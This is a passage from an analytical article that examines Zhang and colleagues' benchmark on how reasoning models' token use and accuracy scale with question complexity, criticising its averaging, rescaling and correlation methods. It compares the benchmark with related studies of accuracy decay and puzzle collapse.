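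The result still holds approximately if combining two questions never changes the total by more than a fixed number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues say it also holds approximately whenever the overhead becomes negligible relative to complexity, which isn't quite right. Suppose a model uses 100 κ log₂(log₂ κ) tokens on long questions. That is 200 tokens per step when κ is 16, 300 when it is 256 and 400 when it is 65,536, and the rate rises without limit. The overhead from combining two questions still becomes negligible relative to their total complexity, so this model has both properties without being proportional. The rate rises so slowly, though, that the exception hardly matters in practice.

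### What a test within one template misses

Monotonicity requires a model to use the same average compute on two equally complex questions, even if one is about chemistry and the other about coding. It also requires the model to be equally accurate on both.

The paper's test of monotonicity can't check this. It uses 40 seed questions (templates), each with 30 variants that differ in the number of repetitions. The resulting 1,200 questions form 719,400 pairs, but only 17,400 (2.4%) come from the same template. Correlations within templates use only those pairs, and by design the two questions in each pair differ in complexity.

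For example, a model might spend 50 tokens per step on a template about matrices and 400 per step on one about a maze of letters. Within each template, the Spearman correlation between steps and tokens would be 1. But the model would write 2,000 tokens for a 5-step maze question and only 1,500 for a 30-step matrix question. If steps were equally complex in both templates, this would violate monotonicity.

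Comparing step counts across templates wouldn't solve the problem, because updating a matrix may take many more Turing machine steps than moving through a maze. Zhang and colleagues say they don't assume every operation needs the same compute. Their test can therefore show that a model tends to write more when it must repeat the same operation more often, which is weaker than the property in the proof. A model that spends 50 tokens per step on algebra and 200 on geometry would pass both this test and the compositionality test, but its compute would not be proportional to complexity.

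### Laws for an ideal model

Both laws describe an ideal model, so an existing model that breaks them doesn't refute them. Zhang and colleagues support the compute law indirectly, by finding that training models to be more compositional improves their accuracy. But that doesn't establish that an ideal model would write a fixed number of tokens per step.

Alternatively, difficulty can be measured by how much reasoning a model needs. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define a question's difficulty as the length of the shortest opening part of a model's reasoning that lets it answer correctly. They cut the reasoning at each line break and made the model answer immediately. On several tests that combine text and images, the models often needed no written reasoning for questions they could solve, but by default they wrote many lines.

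Researchers can measure this, unlike κ, but the measurement probably underestimates the reasoning required because every cut gives the model another chance to guess correctly, especially on multiple-choice questions. Caldarella and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the model, so it can't provide a single ranking of questions by difficulty for all models. Still, the reasoning an efficient model needs seems a better guide to how much it should write than the number of steps a Turing machine would take.

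## What did the test in mathematics, science, language and code find?

Zhang and colleagues test monotonicity with LoRe-Mono, the half of their benchmark with 40 templates of 30 variants each. Over all 40 templates, ten of the 11 models have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.967 between the number of steps and the number of reasoning tokens. The researchers conclude that current models "largely satisfy" monotonicity. That seems right for the average over many step-by-step calculations, but the results for single domains are less uniform, and the researchers' averaging hides some exceptions.

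### How the test works

Mathematics, science, language and code each have ten templates, or seed questions. Each seed question describes a rule and asks for the result of applying it *N* times. Its variants set *N* to each whole number from 1 to 30. Python scripts generate the variants, and the researchers checked every seed question and a sample of the variants by hand.

The variants of a template differ mainly in one number, so they are all about the same length, unlike the questions in most exam collections. If a model writes more on variant 30 than on variant 1, a longer question can't be the reason.

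Each model answered every variant eight times, which makes 9,600 responses per model. The researchers cut off responses at 20,480 tokens, which limits what the test can detect. A model that writes 700 tokens per step reaches the cap at step 30. One that writes 2,000 tokens per step reaches it at step 11, and from there on its measured compute is flat even if it would have written more.

Anyone can download ten of the 11 models, and these ten range from 1.5 billion to 80 billion parameters. Four are "distilled" models, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger DeepSeek-R1. Thinkless-1.5B and AdaptThink-7B had extra training to control the length of their reasoning. The others are Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Nvidia's Nemotron-14B, Alibaba's Qwen3-80B-Next and NovaSky's Sky-T1-32B. The only commercial model is Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the researchers had only summaries of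 its reasoning. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### Four domains, one kind of task

Zhang and colleagues print one seed question from each domain.

In the mathematics question, a sequence starts with two given numbers, x₀ and x₁, and a rule produces each new number from the two before it. On odd steps the rule is

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B xₖ₋₁ + C (xₖ + 1)²

and on even steps it is

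xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ − B xₖ₋₁ + C (xₖ₋₁ + 1)²

Each step keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number M. If A = 2, B = 3, C = 1 and M = 10, with x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2, the first step gives 4 + 3 + 9 = 16, so x₂ is 6. The second gives 12 − 6 + 9 = 15, so x₃ is 5. The task in variant *N* is to find x_N. Variant 1 needs no calculation because x₁ is given in the question.

The science question uses the reactor described earlier, which makes one unit of product per tick as long as it has raw material and a cofactor. The model has to report how much product there is after *N* ticks.

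The language question is a letter maze. The model starts on one cell of a grid and moves right if the cell holds a vowel or down if it holds a consonant, wrapping around at the edges. After each move, it writes down the letter it lands on, then shifts a column up or a row left by one cell, depending on the letter it came from. The answer is the last few letters written down. The instructions use the same symbols for the cell before and after the move, so it is a little unclear which row or column should shift.

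In the code question, the model must work out what a short Python program outputs. The program's first pass moves one letter from the front of a string to the back, the second moves two, and so on, with the count returning to one after it reaches the string's length. Each pass also replaces every vowel with the next one, so *a* becomes *e* and *u* becomes *a*. Starting from "planet", one pass gives "lenitp" and two give "notpli".

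All four questions give the model a starting state, an exact rule and a number of repetitions. The science question requires no knowledge of chemistry, and the language question requires the model to tell vowels from consonants but not to understand grammar or meaning. The model also doesn't have to write a program or find a method. These are only four of the 40 templates, but every template has variants that repeat an identical operation, so the other 36 probably resemble them. Similar results in four domains are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the domains called for different skills.

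### Compute rises in most domains

The table gives the Spearman correlation between the variant number and reasoning tokens. Zhang and colleagues calculate the same correlation for log accuracy, which generally falls as the variant number rises.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Language | Code | All 40 templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.861 | 0.910 | −0.346 | 0.151 | 0.875 |
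| Thinkless-1.5B | 0.943 | 0.961 | 0.648 | 0.794 | 0.976 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.980 | 0.973 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.988 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.901 | 0.970 | 0.991 |
| AdaptThink-7B | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.864 | 0.963 | 0.988 |
| Nemotron-14B | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.917 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
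| Sky-T1-32B | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.711 | 0.874 | 0.967 |
| Qwen3-80B-Next | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.794 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (commercial) | 0.976 | 0.916 | 0.969 | 0.991 | 0.976 |

Of the 44 correlations for single domains, 35 are above 0.9, including those for all 11 models in science. Of the other nine, five are in language, three are in code and one is in mathematics.

A larger model doesn't necessarily have a higher correlation. Qwen3-80B-Next, the largest of the downloadable models, has a correlation of only 0.794 in language, while Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, has 0.936. Over all templates, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the same correlation as Thinkless-1.5B.

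Sky-T1-32B's correlation of 0.711 in language could come, for example, from a steady but very noisy rise in compute, or from a rise followed by a fall. The invented model whose compute rises for 20 levels and then falls for ten has a similar correlation, 0.68. Even a high correlation is compatible with some decline. DeepSeek-R1-7B's overall correlation of 0.991 is what a model would get if its compute rose up to variant 26 and then fell at each of the last four steps, while staying above its level at variant 25. There's no particular reason to think this happened, but the correlation can't rule it out.

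DeepSeek-R1-1.5B is the clear exception, with correlations of −0.346 in language and 0.151 in code. Zhang and colleagues write that in some domains its compute does not systematically increase and "may even decrease". Their caution is appropriate, because with 30 levels the standard calculation gives a p-value of about 0.06 for language and about 0.43 for code. Neither result is strong evidence of a trend, so the number of steps may have little influence on how much this model writes in the two domains.

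The Decoder's news article about the study, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, is less cautious, reporting that in language the model "actually thinks longer on simpler problems". The headline fits the paper's opening example, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about squaring a number than about finding a sum and then squaring it, but not the LoRe-Mono results, where nearly every model wrote more as the number of steps increased.

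### When a model skips its reasoning

Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the weak results for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to code questions on which the model wrote no reasoning and did all its work in the answer. In their example, the model has to trace one pass of a program that works on the string "01938".

The example doesn't explain a low correlation by itself, because it comes from variant 1, the easiest. If that variant gets the fewest tokens, this matches the expected order and raises the correlation.

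Empty reasoning would lower the correlation only if it also happened on harder variants. Suppose a model normally writes 600 tokens on variant 1 and 1,100 on variant 25. If four of the eight runs on variant 25 have empty reasoning, its average drops to 550, below the average for variant 1. A few such drops among the harder variants could nearly erase a clear upward trend. Zhang and colleagues say the failure is occasional, but we would need the number of empty runs at each variant to know whether it explains the correlation of 0.151.

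The failure could explain the language result only if it also happened in language, and the paper mentions it only for code. The templates don't seem to be the obstacle, since the same model's correlation in code rose to 0.914 after fine-tuning.

### Averaging before ranking

In the last column of the table, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B has a correlation of 0.875 over all 40 templates, which is puzzling because its four domain correlations average 0.394. Six of the other models have a higher correlation over all templates than in any single domain.

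This happens because Zhang and colleagues average the token counts before they calculate the correlation. At each variant number, they take the mean over the 40 templates, which gives a single curve with 30 points, and then they rank those points. They don't calculate a correlation for each template and average the 40 results. The correlation for a domain comes from a similar curve that averages ten templates.

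An invented example with four templates and five variants shows how much the order matters. Its token counts are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Variant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template P | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Template Q | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Template R | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Template S | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
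| Average of the four | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

No template has a correlation of 1, and on template S the model writes less with every added step. The correlations for the four templates average 0.375, but the average of the four curves rises at every step, so its correlation is 1.

The dips in P, Q and R mostly fall at different variants, so averaging cancels them out. If they are just noise from a small number of runs, this makes the underlying trend clearer. But averaging also hides the decline in S, which is a real violation of monotonicity, because the other three templates rise.

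Averaging over 40 templates can hide much larger exceptions. Suppose a model's scaled compute rises linearly from 0 to 1 on 30 templates and falls linearly from 1 to 0 on the other ten. The average then rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the correlation is 1, even though the ten falling templates could make up an entire domain. Without noise, the correlation would be 1 even if 19 of the 40 templates fell, because the average would still rise from 0.475 to 0.525.

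Something milder probably happened with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Its compute rises fairly clearly in mathematics and science. If its language and code curves are mostly noise, they average out to a nearly flat line, and the order of the 30 points depends mainly on the other two domains.

Averaging also raises the correlation of a model that behaves the same way on every template. Suppose the scaled compute rises linearly from 0 to 1 on every template, and the measured counts have an error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The Pearson correlation would be about 0.83 for one template, 0.98 for the average of ten and 0.99 for the average of 40, and the Spearman correlation would behave similarly. Many of the published values follow this pattern, with about 0.97 in a typical domain and 0.99 over all templates, so the increase from one column to the other is an effect of averaging and provides no new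 information about the model.

The domain correlations have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Average compute across the ten science templates can rise at every step even if compute falls on two of them and rises on the other eight. So the correlation in science could be 0.97 while the model writes less on a few templates as the steps increase, and only separate results for each template would show this.

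Averaging over many templates is a reasonable way to test whether a model tends to write more on longer calculations, especially with only eight runs per variant. But monotonicity, as Zhang and colleagues define it, applies to every pair of questions, and an average curve can't establish that.

### Putting every template on the same scale

Before averaging, Zhang and colleagues rescale the token counts for each question to a common range, so that no single one dominates. Their brief description doesn't spell out the calculation, but the usual formula is

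scaled count = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

where the lowest and highest counts presumably come from the 30 variants of the same template. The variant with the fewest tokens then gets 0 and the one with the most gets 1.

Scaling the counts makes sense. Suppose a model's count rises from 2,000 to 14,000 tokens on a maze and from 300 to 900 on the reactor. In a plain average, a random dip of 700 tokens on the maze would outweigh the reactor's entire 600-token rise. After scaling, both templates go from 0 to 1 and count equally.

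Scaling keeps the order of the variants, so it doesn't change the correlation for a single template. But it changes the average curve and removes how many tokens the model starts from on each template and how many it adds. A template on which compute rises from 1,000 tokens to 1,030 counts as much as one on which it rises from 1,000 to 15,000. Neither the average curve nor its correlation can then show whether compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, as the compute law predicts.

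Scaling can also inflate noise. If a model writes between 490 and 510 tokens on every variant of a template, with no trend, scaling stretches that 20-token range to run from 0 to 1. That noise then counts as much as a large, steady rise on another template. If the token count is the same on every variant, the scaled value is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

A single runaway response has the opposite effect. Suppose the variants of a template normally average between 300 and 900 tokens, but one of the eight runs on a variant that usually takes 500 reaches the cap of 20,480. That variant's average jumps to about 3,000. All the other variants then lie in the bottom 22% of the scale, so the template's steady rise contributes much less to the average curve than it should. Ranking the variants within each template would avoid this problem, although it would still discard the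 size of the rise.

### Does the variant number order complexity?

LoRe-Mono relies on the assumption that a higher variant number always means a more complex question. Zhang and colleagues write that this holds "by design", because each variant repeats the operation once more than the one before. But they define complexity as the length of the shortest correct solution, and repeating the operation isn't always the shortest way to the answer.

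They checked by hand for shortcuts, looking mainly for periodic answers. If the answers to a template alternated between 0 and 1, for example, a model could work out the answer to variant 30 from the pattern without doing 30 steps.

The reactor question passes that check, but its shortcut works for any starting values. Let A₀ be the starting amount of raw material, C₀ the starting number of cofactors and *k* the number of ticks between returned cofactors. The number of units made in *n* ticks is the smallest of three quantities:

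min(n, A₀, C₀ + ⌊(n − 1)/k⌋)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The reactor can't make more than one unit per tick, can't use more raw material than it has, and can't use more cofactors than have become available. A cofactor that returns at the end of tick *n* comes too late to be used, so the formula uses *n* − 1. Any product present at the start is added to the result.

With A₀ = 20, C₀ = 3, k = 4 and n = 10, the formula gives min(10, 20, 3 + 2) = 5. Going through the ticks one at a time gives the same answer.

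| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cofactors before the tick | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Units made so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Many neighbouring variants have the same answer because nothing happens on most of the later ticks. If the reactor started with only 5 units of raw material, the answer would be 5 for every variant from 9 to 30.

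The code question also has a shortcut. Moving letters around and replacing vowels don't interfere with each other, so a model can add up all the moves and do them at once. For "planet" and 30 passes, each group of six passes moves 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 letters, so the five groups move 105. Moving six letters leaves a six-letter word unchanged, and 105 divided by 6 leaves a remainder of 3. The vowel replacements cycle every five passes, so 30 passes leave the vowels unchanged. The answer is "planet" with its first three letters moved to the back, or "netpla".

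The shortcut produces a visible cycle only for some strings. A five-letter string repeats every five passes, which a check for periodic answers should detect. A six-letter word like "planet" takes 60 passes to complete a full cycle, so 30 variants are too few to show it.

The mathematics and language questions seem safer from shortcuts. The squared term in the sequence makes it hard to skip steps, and the maze changes after every move. Neither has an obvious formula, though one may exist.

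A model that finds the shortcut formula for the reactor needs about the same number of tokens for 10 ticks as for 30, so its correlation on that template would be close to zero. It would score poorly on LoRe-Mono even though it was using its compute well. A model that works through every tick would have a correlation near 1. All 11 models have correlations above 0.9 in science, which suggests that they mostly simulate the steps, but these are averages over ten templates and can't show what the models did on the reactor template.

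Zhang and colleagues could defend the ordering by restricting what counts as a solution. Their definition uses a verifier to check which sequences of steps are valid, and a strict verifier could accept only a full record of every tick. More ticks would then always mean more steps. But complexity would measure the length of one prescribed method, and it would be unclear why an ideal model should follow that method. It's more accurate to say that the variant number orders the questions by how long they take to simulate.

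It is hard to tell how common such shortcuts are among the other 36 templates. The paper's printed examples leave the starting values blank, so readers can't tell how many variants share an answer, even for the reactor. The Decoder reported that the code and benchmarks were publicly available, but in April 2026 the code repository of Zhang and colleagues offered three fine-tuned models and a notice that the code release was still "under construction".

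## What does the correlation with log accuracy add?

For each model, Zhang and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation between the variant number and log accuracy, the logarithm of the share of sampled answers that are correct. They expect a negative correlation because accuracy should fall as a question requires more steps. They use the logarithm because the accuracy law predicts that log accuracy falls linearly.

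For a single template, taking the logarithm doesn't change ρ, because it keeps the scores in the same order. It matters here only because Zhang and colleagues average over templates before ranking the variants.

### Averaging logarithms

In this invented example, a model answers two variants of two templates.

| | Accuracy, template 1 | Accuracy, template 2 | Mean accuracy | Mean log accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
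| Variant 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Variant 11 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Variant 11 is easier than variant 10 by mean accuracy but harder by mean log accuracy. Mean log accuracy ranks variants by the product of their template accuracies, which is the chance of getting every template right if the results are independent. That chance is 25% for variant 10 and 18% for variant 11. Halving the accuracy on any template halves the product, so a fall from 20% to 10% on one template counts as much as a fall from 100% to 50% on another.

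Averaging log accuracy across templates, rather than accuracy itself, preserves the straight line that the accuracy law predicts. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time on one template and 80% of the time on another. Mean accuracy is 51% at 10 steps and 37% at 30. It doesn't fall exponentially, since an exponential curve that starts at 100% and passes through 51% at 10 steps would reach 13% at 30. Mean log accuracy, however, falls by 0.117 at every step. Rank correlation uses only the order of these averages, so it can't show whether they lie on a straight line.

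### What to do with a score of zero

The logarithm of zero is undefined, and zeros are common with eight samples per question. A model with a true accuracy of 10% on a question gets all eight answers wrong 43% of the time. Even at a true accuracy of 20%, this happens 17% of the time.

One option is to leave the zeros out, but then mean log accuracy can rise even when mean accuracy falls. Suppose a model scores 100% on five templates and 12.5% (one correct answer out of eight) on another five. On a harder variant, the scores drop to 87.5% and zero. Mean accuracy falls from 56% to 44%, but with the zeros left out, mean log accuracy rises from −1.04 to −0.13 because the five worst templates no longer count.

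Another option is to add a small constant to every score, but the result can depend on the constant. In the next example, a model always solves nine of ten templates on variant X and never solves the tenth. On variant Y, it solves each of the ten half the time.

| Treatment of zeros | Mean log, variant X | Mean log, variant Y | Variant that looks harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 0.00 | −0.69 | Y |
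| Add 0.01 to every score | −0.45 | −0.67 | Y |
| Add 0.000001 to every score | −1.38 | −0.69 | X |

With the smallest constant, one failed template makes a variant with 90% mean accuracy look harder than one with 50%.

Zhang and colleagues don't state how they handled accuracies of zero. They may have dropped those questions, since their accuracy law covers only questions with an accuracy above zero, but that condition is part of the theory and doesn't show how they processed the data. Their code would show how they handled them, but they had not released it as of April 2026. Their correlations for models that often score zero are therefore hard to interpret.

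### The published correlations

The table gives the log-accuracy correlations for the ten downloadable models.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Language | Code | All 40 templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | −0.795 | −0.864 | −0.210 | −0.487 | −0.868 |
| Thinkless-1.5B | −0.951 | −0.934 | −0.556 | −0.539 | −0.960 |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.965 | −0.802 | −0.911 | −0.822 | −0.954 |
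| DeepSeek-R1-7B | −0.946 | −0.876 | −0.899 | −0.818 | −0.978 |
| AdaptThink-7B | −0.963 | −0.949 | −0.904 | −0.888 | −0.972 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | −0.944 | −0.796 | −0.924 | −0.843 | −0.947 |
| Nemotron-14B | −0.778 | −0.751 | −0.793 | −0.911 | −0.913 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | −0.888 | −0.888 | −0.803 | −0.933 | −0.981 |
| Sky-T1-32B | −0.939 | −0.876 | −0.783 | −0.860 | −0.963 |
| Qwen3-80B-Next | −0.403 | −0.551 | −0.774 | −0.907 | −0.973 |

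All 40 correlations for single domains are negative, so accuracy tends to fall as the number of steps rises. But they are generally weaker than the correlations for compute. Of the 40, 14 are below −0.9, while 31 of the 40 compute correlations for the same models are above 0.9.

Six correlations are weaker than −0.6, all from the smallest and largest models in the table. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters have them in language and code, and Qwen3-80B-Next has them in mathematics and science. The commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, has a correlation of only −0.321 in language, which with 30 variants gives a p-value of about 0.08. Google releases only summaries of the model's reasoning, but that can't explain the weak correlation, because scoring an answer doesn't require seeing the reasoning.

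Qwen3-80B-Next and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write more as the steps increase, with compute correlations between 0.969 and 0.984 in the same domains, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they respond badly to difficulty. The extra writing may keep their accuracy from falling much.

### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1, so it doesn't change with difficulty among questions a model always fails or among questions it always solves. Researchers call these two ranges of difficulty the floor and the ceiling.

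Two models can have the same ρ even if one fails almost every problem and the other solves almost every problem. Suppose the first model's accuracy falls over the first five of 30 levels and is zero from level 6 on. Its ρ is −0.65 if the 25 zeros count as ties, and averages about −0.42 if a few lucky answers put those 25 levels in a random order. A much better model that is always right through level 25, then gets steadily worse over the last five levels, also has a ρ of −0.65, or about −0.42 on average if a few stray mistakes scramble the first 25 levels.

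A strong model can follow the accuracy law perfectly and still have a weak correlation. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would get 97% of 30-step questions right. A domain has ten templates with eight samples each, so each variant gets 80 answers. The expected number of mistakes would rise from about 0.1 at variant 1 to 2.4 at variant 30, and random variation in such small counts would weaken the correlation to roughly −0.5. The two weak values for Qwen3-80B-Next, −0.403 and −0.551, fall on either side of that.

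A ceiling could explain the weak results for Qwen3-80B-Next, and a floor could explain those for the two smallest models. The correlations alone can't confirm either explanation, but readers can check both against the accuracy curves, which Zhang and colleagues plot alongside the compute curves. A curve that stays near 100% indicates a ceiling, one that stays near zero indicates a floor, and one that fluctuates around 50% would need some other explanation.

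Qwen3-80B-Next has a correlation of −0.973 over all 40 templates, despite its weak results in two domains. In the 99.9% example, averaging over 40 templates instead of ten would strengthen the correlation only to about −0.8. Steeper falls in accuracy in language and code probably explain much of the remaining difference. Zhang and colleagues mention rescaling token counts but not accuracy, so a template whose accuracy falls from 100% to 12.5% presumably changes the average log accuracy about 16 times as much as one whose accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%.

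Ceilings also affect their compositionality test for accuracy, which checks whether the log accuracy on two questions asked together equals the sum of the separate log accuracies. The score is the sum of the absolute differences over 250 pairs, divided by the total size of the separate sums, so lower is better. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B always solved a question about cookies and one about polynomials separately, but solved both together only 25% of the time. This pair adds 1.39 to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. A model that is nearly always right on single questions has a very small denominator, so its score can become very large. Qwen3-80B-Next scores 1.487 and Thinkless-1.5B scores 0.694, but the difference may reflect how often each model solves the single questions more than how closely each follows the law.

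### Leaving out the floor

One way to deal with a floor is to exclude it from the analysis, as Liu and Ran (2026) did in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*. They compared two ways for models to solve arithmetic word problems, reasoning in ordinary language and writing a program in Lean, a formal language, for a computer to run. The 2,000 questions varied in the length of the numbers (three to six digits) and the number of operations (two to six), with 100 questions for each combination. The models had extended reasoning turned off or had a limit of a few hundred tokens, so the study's statistics are more useful here than its findings about the models.

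Liu and Ran measured how fast accuracy fell with each added operation, using only the questions with two, three or four operations, because several of the ordinary-language curves had flattened near zero at five or six. Their results for Qwen3-0.6B on six-digit questions, with one worked example and no special training, show why leaving out the longer questions matters.

| Operations | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
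| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct out of 100, ordinary language | 32 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct out of 100, Lean | 53 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 4 |

A straight line through the first three ordinary-language scores falls by 13.5 points per operation. A line through all five falls by only 8.2 points, because the last two scores had almost no room to drop. The model seems to cope better with added operations only because the test included questions it couldn't solve.

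The floor can also distort a comparison between methods. With special training, the two smaller models lost accuracy more slowly with Lean than with ordinary language as the numbers got longer, but this reversed at five and six operations. That may be because the ordinary-language scores were already too low to fall much further. Liu and Ran warn that floors, ceilings and unequal starting points can still influence their slopes within the range they kept.

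Excluding the floor discards useful information, because a score of 0 out of 100 is good evidence that accuracy is very low. The choice of cut-off also affects the correlation, particularly when only three points remain.

### Fitting a curve

Even without zeros, floors or ceilings, ρ can't show whether accuracy falls exponentially. It is −1 for each of these invented models.

| Steps | 10 | 20 | 30 |
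| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential fall | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| Straight-line fall | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Sudden collapse | 99% | 50% | 1% |

Only the first model keeps the same share of its accuracy, about 60%, with every ten added steps. Researchers have to fit curves to the actual accuracies to find out which shape describes a real model.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, did this for five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models had four tasks:

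- add up *n* whole numbers between 0 and 100
- decide whether a string of *n* brackets is properly nested
- decide whether a string of *n* zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones
- find the number at a given position in a list of *n* numbers

The sizes ran from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems at each size. Laber and colleagues modelled the probability of solving a problem of size *n* as

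p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the starting accuracy, p∞ is the level at which accuracy flattens out, and ν (nu) is the decay scale. Each time *n* grows by ν, the gap between accuracy and its final level shrinks to about 37% of what it was. If accuracy starts at 100% and ends at zero, the formula becomes the accuracy law with λ = 1/ν.

The fit treats the number of correct answers out of 100 as a binomial count, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. It can include scores of zero because it doesn't take the logarithm of an observed score. A true accuracy of 1% produces 0 out of 100 about 37% of the time, and the fit accounts for this.

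On addition, the decay scale rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. If accuracy decayed from 100% toward zero, the smallest model would solve 15% of problems with 50 numbers, and the largest would solve 87%. The largest model has 47 times as many parameters but only 14 times the decay scale. A Spearman correlation would not show these differences, because it could be −1 for both models.

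The final level p∞ allows accuracy to level off above zero. The bracket task has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The larger models levelled off near 50 correct answers out of 100, but the smaller ones levelled off near zero because they often failed to give any answer.

The result depends strongly on whether the models share this floor. When Laber and colleagues required all five models to have the same floor on the bracket task, they estimated that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the decay scale by about 1.6. When they let each model have its own floor, the estimate dropped to about 1.05, and the data were also compatible with no growth. The version with separate floors predicted held-out results better. There is therefore little evidence that larger models have a longer decay scale on brackets, though the evidence for addition is strong.

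Exponential decay fits the addition data well, but both versions assume it, so comparing them doesn't show whether a straight line or a sudden collapse would fit better. The smallest model has a decay scale of 26, so nearly all of its fall in accuracy happens by size 100. The study tested only four sizes in that range (2, 10, 50 and 100), so the shape of the curve is less certain for the smallest model than for the largest.

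### Counting only correct answers

Laber and colleagues also measured how many tokens the models wrote, averaging only over correct answers. This average grew roughly as a fixed power of *n*. On the task of finding a number in a list, the power was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made correct responses only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. Larger models didn't write consistently shorter solutions.

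Averaging over correct answers makes sense for measuring how much compute a correct solution takes. It also excludes runs that reached the 75,000-token limit, which Laber and colleagues counted as wrong if the reasoning was unfinished. But it doesn't measure how much compute the model uses across all attempts at problems of a given size, as these invented numbers show.

| | Small problems | Large problems, long failures | Large problems, short failures |
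| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved out of 100 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Average tokens when right | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Average tokens when wrong | 8,000 | 12,000 | 500 |
| Average tokens over all runs | 3,050 | 10,200 | 1,000 |

In both cases, correct responses are 20% longer on the large problems than on the small ones. Over all runs, compute more than triples if the model's failed attempts are long, and falls by two thirds if they are short. The average over correct answers can therefore keep rising while a model uses less and less compute on problems it can't solve. If a model solves no problems of a given size, there is no average to report, and Laber and colleagues leave out those cases.

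The problems a model solves may also be easier than others of the same size. In a list of 500 numbers, finding the one at position 3 takes much less counting than finding the one at position 480. If a model succeeds mostly on early positions, its correct responses will be short for the length of the list, which could partly explain the slow growth on that task. On the bracket task, the correct answers may also include lucky guesses, where the model didn't work out the solution.

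## Does compute keep rising once problems are beyond a model's reach?

LoRe-Mono's questions require at most 30 repetitions, so they show little about how the stronger models behave on problems they have almost no chance of solving. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple studied such problems in June 2025 and found that token use rose with difficulty, as described earlier, but then fell near the accuracy collapse, the problem size beyond which a model solves almost nothing. Later studies have found both this decline and its opposite.

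### The 2025 puzzle study

The study used four puzzles of adjustable size:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap ends of a row with one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 15 moves with three of each colour.
- **River Crossing**, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
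- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a given pattern.

Each model attempted every puzzle size 25 times, with a budget of up to 64,000 tokens. The number of thinking tokens at first rose roughly in proportion to puzzle size, then fell, most steeply for OpenAI's o3-mini and least steeply for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most responses ended well below the token limit, so the models could have written more.

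Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves. If this filter removed responses that gave up without listing any moves, and those were short, the real decline was larger than the published one.

They also put the solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size, which suggests that carrying out the moves was itself difficult. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a version of Tower of Hanoi with ten disks and shuffled labels, where the model only has to write the first *c* moves. The prompt gives a rule for every move. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the model should move the third disk. Accuracy collapsed here too when *c* was large,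 so a model can fail on a long puzzle even when it doesn't have to search for a solution.

### Written moves and impossible crossings

The strongest objection concerned the length of the answer. The table assumes that each move takes 10 tokens to write.

| Disks | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves | 63 | 127 | 255 | 1,023 | 8,191 |
| Tokens to write the list once | 630 | 1,270 | 2,550 | 10,230 | 81,910 |
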